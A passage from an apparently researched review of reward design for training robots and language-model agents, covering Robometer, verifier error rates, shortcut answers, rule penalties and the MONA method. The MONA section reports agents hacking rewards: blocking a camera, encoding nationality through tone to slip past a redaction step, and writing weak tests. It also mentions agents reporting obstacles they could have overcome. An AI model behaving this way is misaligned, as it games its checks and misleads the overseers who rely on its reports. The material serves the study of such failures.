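| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes, after training | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
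| Drawer, Robometer, other initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes, after training | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

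All nine predictions held, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The rise to 16% with the repaired drawer reward was no larger than the rise with the simulator's measure.

The stacking experiments are the most convincing because the same reward led to opposite results. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. Training therefore increased wrong-object stacks when the decoy was in that position and eliminated them when the target was. When training included both decoys, the blue decoy's low scores also pushed the policy towards the target's position.

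But the check depends on choosing the right comparison, which requires the designer to know which behaviours the policy can exchange for one another. On the drawer task, comparing wrong-object failures (0.61) only with successes (0.64) would have missed the increase in these failures from the first initial policy. In stacking with the target second, wrong-object stacks disappeared, but comparing them with the average of 0.34 for all attempts would have predicted growth.

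### A repair and a test on a real robot

Gentler training would only have delayed the problem. In the runs from the other initial policy, wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images given to Robometer. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state and moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original position. They then rendered the images again and scored them with the same model. In the new images, a robot that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have opened nothing.

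With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's measure. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help. Removing the reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm did not help either, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. The repair requires access to the simulator's state and handles only failures that involve moving unnamed objects.

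The researchers also tested the policies on a real robot without further training. They used three trained policies for each reward, with 40 trials per policy:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the repaired reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer led to 14.2 points more wrong-object failures than training on the simulator's measure. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the increase is clear but its size is uncertain.

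### Errors that do no harm

Not every mistake in a reward matters. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that an error's effect depends on the initial policy and the training algorithm. They analyse a simplified language model that answers a single prompt and trains on exact gradients. If its possible answers share no features, the model's preference for answer $y$, before conversion into a probability, changes at the rate

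$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $V$ is the policy's average reward.

An error is therefore usually harmless if the wrongly scored answer still earns less reward than the policy's initial average, unless that answer is the best one. An error on a very unlikely answer also has little effect, but only for a limited time. The proof requires such an answer to be exponentially less likely the longer training lasts. The wrong-object failures met neither condition, because they scored above average and made up 14% of attempts.

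Some errors in the reward can help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has 20%, and all others are worth −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the policy's preference for the mediocre answer initially grows at 0.284, over 17 times as fast as the 0.016 for the best answer. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre answer. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the preference for it starts to fall, and the policy can come to favor the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

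They tested a related prediction by training a small language model to satisfy two constraints, such as starting a response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one with partial credit, but learned both with the stricter reward. In other cases, the model learned both with partial credit and failed with the stricter reward. An initial difference in difficulty therefore suggests that partial credit may fail, but doesn't reliably predict it.

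*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) identifies another way an imperfect reward can help. It analyzes a single update in which a policy learns to imitate its successful attempts. In each state, the ratio of the improvement from a proxy to the improvement from the true reward is the product of two factors. The first is the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the true ones. The second is how many times more the chance of success varies between actions under the proxy than under the true reward, with each variation measured relative to the average chance. If the variation is twice as large and the correlation is 0.7, the proxy brings 1.4 times the improvement.

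In Russo's example, one of 100 options is reliably good, and the rewards of the rest vary widely around a lower average. Counting only high rewards as successes helps the policy find the good option. But if the threshold is too high, the policy starts to favour the variable options because their rewards occasionally exceed it, and the update makes the policy worse.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests, like *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, that overrating behaviour does more harm than underrating it. It compared an otherwise correct reward that left out some subgoals with one that covered every subgoal but also gave small one-off rewards in irrelevant places, and the second did more harm. In a navigation task, agents trained with one of two rewards based on vision-language models scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for an agent without such a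 reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

Shang and colleagues used their theory to improve the usual accuracy test for reward models. Their version ignores a ranking error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the improvement in performance stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is too weak a basis for approving a reward before training.

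### What a sufficient test would need

A stronger test would report scores separately for each type of failure. For the shopping agent, these might include looping, ordering the wrong item, stalling at payment and never reaching the cart. A designer can't list every type in advance, so someone should also read the highest-scoring failures and add any new types to the list.

The attempts should come from the policy the designer is about to train, since its average reward and common failures affect what training reinforces. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for their check, compared with 5,040 for a training run. That is enough to study failures that make up 14% of attempts, but a sample of 512 has about a 60% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

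The first test can miss rare and new behaviours, so the designer must keep measuring outcomes during training with something other than the reward. *EvoRS* (2026) also concludes that developers must evaluate a reward on the responses the policy produces as it trains. For the shopping agent, a program could read the shop's order records at each checkpoint and count successes and every type of failure. The success rate alone would not have shown that the robots were opening the wrong drawer more often.

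If the reward is a learned model, its developers can also update it as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to training examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting cannot correct the scores of behaviour missing from the examples, so developers would need new labels for that behaviour.

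## Is the final check the right standard?

Luo and colleagues knew that their robots had opened the wrong drawer because the simulator recorded which drawer moved. Few designers have such a record, so they usually trust the same outcome check they train on. But that check can be wrong, it can accept a right answer that came from an invalid method, and it usually doesn't test whether the agent broke any rules along the way.

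### Errors in the outcome check

Success is especially hard to check for computer-use agents, which operate websites and other software through the screen. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people label 140 attempts by such an agent. They compared the labels with the verdicts of their own Universal Verifier and two verifiers from earlier projects, WebVoyager and WebJudge.

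| Verifier | Language model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

Accepting failures does the most damage when success is rare. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, WebVoyager with GPT-4o would correctly accept 7.6% of all attempts and wrongly accept 40.5%, so about 84% of the rewarded attempts would be failures. With a newer language model, the two older verifiers accepted fewer failures but also rejected more successes.

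The Universal Verifier's 1% is probably optimistic, because its developers refined it on the same 140 attempts. On 106 other attempts, it accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. Those figures use labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasoning. Against the labels they gave before reading it, the verifier rejected 62% of successes. Human labels can also be wrong. An expert on the team reviewed 30 attempts that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successful and judged 8 to be failures.

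Screenshots can also miss the decisive evidence, such as the contents of a saved file. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore let verifiers inspect the software after the agent finished. They tested three models not trained as verifiers, ranging from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. Averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks, the models' verdicts matched those of the benchmarks' own checking programs only 68% to 70% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter model trained as a verifier reached 74%.

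An imperfect check can still improve an agent. Before training, the agent in this study solved 123 of 280 tasks within four tries. Training raised this to 128 with the untrained verifier and 132 with the trained one. The four-task difference is too small to show that the more accurate verifier produced a better agent.

### Good work on a blocked task

An agent can work well and still fail a task, for example because a website requires a login that the agent doesn't have or the product is out of stock. Rosset and colleagues therefore score the process separately from the outcome. For each task, a language model writes a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. The process score is the share of points that the agent earns on the criteria that turn out to apply. An agent that finds the right product, reaches a login page and reports the problem can earn a full process score even though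 it fails the task.

On one set of web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 passed on process in 63.5% of attempts but on outcome in 39.9%. Blocked tasks explain only part of this gap. An attempt passed on process if it earned 80% of the points, so it could pass despite a mistake that ruined the result.

If a website blocks every attempt at a task, GRPO gets no learning signal from the outcome reward. If it blocks only some, training discourages sensible actions in the attempts that happened to be blocked. A process reward avoids both problems, but it could teach an agent to report obstacles it could have overcome. The verifier would have to check that each obstacle was real and that the agent had made a reasonable effort.

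### Right answers by the wrong method

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked whether language models solved mathematics, physics and chemistry problems by guessing, searching or recall instead of the reasoning each problem was meant to test. They found these shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On the two harder sets, shortcuts accounted for between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's correct answers.

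In one physics problem, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola and added a two-line justification. In a chemistry problem, a model recalled a thallium salt that matched the given share of metal but didn't check whether other salts matched too.

Some of the flagged methods would satisfy many users. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found the primes. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the primes it found must be the right ones. This method is a shortcut only if the problem was meant to test number theory.

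The rates are also approximate because a panel of language models judged which solutions used shortcuts. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable where shortcuts are common. But with those error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions used one. The experts also found that about 3% of the sampled problems had wrong reference answers or could not be solved as stated.

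In another test, Ren and colleagues told models to derive their answers properly or admit that they couldn't. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems answered correctly without shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers the panel considered shortcuts.

Scoring each step for correctness, as some process reward models do, would not reliably solve this problem, because every step of a numerical search can be correct. When Ren and colleagues tried a checker that looks for mistaken steps, it passed 15% of the correct answers that used shortcuts and flagged 53% of the correct answers that didn't.

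They conjecture that training on final answers encourages shortcuts, because guessing and checking can earn a reward while giving up earns nothing. They have not tested this in training. In the closest evidence, Uesato and colleagues found that step feedback made flawed reasoning behind right answers less common, but they counted mistakes rather than shortcuts such as guessing and checking.

### Penalties for forbidden actions

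People often care how an agent reaches its goal. Someone who asks an agent to settle a billing dispute may not want it to phone outside business hours or skip the bank's identity checks. Breaking such rules can make success more likely, so a reward based only on the outcome may encourage the agent to break them.

Li and Shi trained agents to follow rules of this kind by having a program check every action. The tokens that produced a forbidden action receive a penalty, and an action that meets a requirement receives a credit. Like the progress rewards in their proof experiments, these penalties and credits can give the agent something to learn from when every attempt fails.

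In simplified administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. When training included penalties and credits, success stayed high and violations almost disappeared. A designer could instead count any attempt with a violation as a failure, but if the agent starts out breaking rules nearly every time, almost every group of attempts would consist entirely of failures.

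Li and Shi also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench's command-line tasks, where the program penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The table shows averages over five runs:

| Per attempt | With penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions | about 13 | about 4 |
| Success rate | 9.7% | 12.2% |

The agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not become safer by doing less. The difference in success is within the variation between runs. But both agents failed about nine times in ten, so the experiment can't show whether following the rules would make a capable agent less successful.

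### The inaction trap

A penalty on its own can teach an agent to do nothing, because doing nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, the proof-checking program, using only a penalty for steps that caused errors. Success fell to about zero in all three runs. When they added credit for progress, two of the three runs still collapsed, while the third reached 100% success.

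Even with an outcome reward, doing nothing can be the better choice when success is rare. Suppose the shopping agent loses 0.1 if it pays without checking the price, and payment succeeds 5% of the time. Paying without checking then earns −0.05 on average, which is worse than doing nothing. Checking first would earn 0.05, but the agent has to try that before training can reinforce it.

Li and Shi give four rules for designing penalties:

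1. Penalise specific actions that a program can detect. Never penalise a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that follows the rule.
4. Make sure that the agent tries the right action early in training, for instance by showing it a few demonstrations, and that it can't easily cheat the rule.

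In their tests, penalties without the credits and demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

The rules must also suit the task. On Tau-Bench's airline tasks, Li and Shi first used general rules, such as confirming before making certain tool calls. These rules had little to do with the reward, and within a few iterations the agent avoided the risky calls altogether. Rules from the airline's policy did not cause this. Some of these rules required steps such as looking up a reservation before changing it, and others banned invalid changes, such as altering a basic-economy booking.

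However, neither kind of policy rule beat outcome-only training on average. In one comparison, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone, and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules about invalid changes. Li and Shi attribute this to the fact that such rules specify which changes are allowed, but not which one the customer wants. The comparison measured only the benchmark's reward, so it would not show whether the agent broke fewer rules.

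### Judging steps instead of results

Some researchers would sometimes let a judgement of the steps override measured success. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They would build AI systems from steps that people understand and train each step on whether it does its own job well. They compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

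One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's reasons is that the results of long-range forecasts or policy decisions may come too late to train on, or never come. The other reason is safety. An outcome measure can't fully distinguish between things going well and things seeming to go well. If tampering with the measure becomes easier than doing the task, a capable enough system trained on that measure will eventually tamper with it. They think people may be able to avoid this by understanding what each part of a system does and why.

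Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always score better on any single measure. Systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Developers who supervise steps may therefore have to accept worse measured performance than their competitors. One commenter on Ought's post suggested that people's limited supervision time might be better spent specifying the desired outcome more carefully.

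### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and later ones. MONA instead credits the action at step $t$ only with

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not see what the action actually led to. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a later trick unless the overseer approves of the first step.

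With the shopping agent's original cart bonus, ordinary training can favour removing the mouse from the cart, because the agent can then earn another 0.1 by adding it again. If the same bonus serves as the overseer's approval under MONA, removing the mouse earns 0 and ordering it earns 1, so the agent orders it. But if ordering first required an unrewarded step, such as opening the checkout page, pressing "add to cart" again would earn more than that step. MONA therefore needs an overseer who recognises and rewards every necessary step.

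Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks that allowed cheating over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too simple, and code that passed them without solving the whole problem. MONA scored lower on the same reward, but its code did better on hidden tests.

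In the second task, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The decisions of the model trained with MONA did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

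The third task was a grid world in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera and push in two blocks, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approvals less accurate, an agent had to plan over more steps to solve the task.

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan task, a second model with fixed weights decided on each rewritten application, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality to the second model. For the same reason, MONA can't use step labels that come from sampled continuations.

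MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Its main drawback is that an agent can't easily learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which played a famous move that experts first took for a blunder. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. All three tasks contained a deliberate opportunity to cheat, so the results don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

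### Approval is also a proxy

Using human approval instead of an outcome check substitutes one proxy for another. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make an overseer believe that an action will turn out well.

People may also find steps harder to judge than results. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed about the outcome in 79.6% of 103 attempts and about the process in 72.8%. The difference is only seven attempts, so it is weak evidence. A more telling result is that the annotators changed 34 of their judgements about outcomes after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator described a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the annotator was inclined to trust the result, but a cheaper car was visible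 in the list.

A model's judgement of steps can fail as a reward even when it is fairly accurate. Li and Shi had a 1.7-billion-parameter agent judge its own rule violations during training. It flagged every violation that their program caught, and 94% of the violations it flagged were correct. But the agent never completed a task and still averaged 0.94 violations per attempt. When the penalties came from the program instead, the agent's success rate averaged 33% and it averaged 0.38 violations per attempt. The spread of the results suggests that only one of the three runs with the program's penalties succeeded, so the program's advantage is uncertain.

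An overseer who never sees results can keep approving plans that don't work. But if rewards depend only on results, an agent can keep being rewarded for harm that the final check doesn't measure. Which error matters more depends on the task and on how well the overseer understands the agent's work.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Comparing the outcome check with the overseer's approval requires a measure of final success that is more accurate than either and isn't used in training, like the hidden tests in the programming task. Researchers could collect attempts on which the check and the overseer disagree, have experts investigate each attempt thoroughly, and count how often each standard was right. They would then need to train one agent on outcomes and another on approval and repeat the count, because training can make either standard's errors more common. The argument for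 MONA concerns agents whose plans people can't follow, so the experiment should also vary how much the overseer knows compared with the agent.

When an obstacle blocks a task, researchers could remove it, for instance by supplying a missing login, and let the agent continue from the same point. If attempts with high process scores then succeeded more often than those with low scores, the process score would have measured something useful that the outcome check missed.

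To test the conjecture about shortcuts, researchers could train one copy of a model on final answers alone and another on final answers plus valid derivations, then test both on new problems that can't be solved by guessing or searching. For penalties, the most useful experiment would repeat the TerminalBench comparison with a model that already completes most of the tasks. If its success rate stayed the same, designers would not have to choose between the two standards on those tasks. If it fell, whoever sets the task would have to decide how much success to give up for fewer violations.
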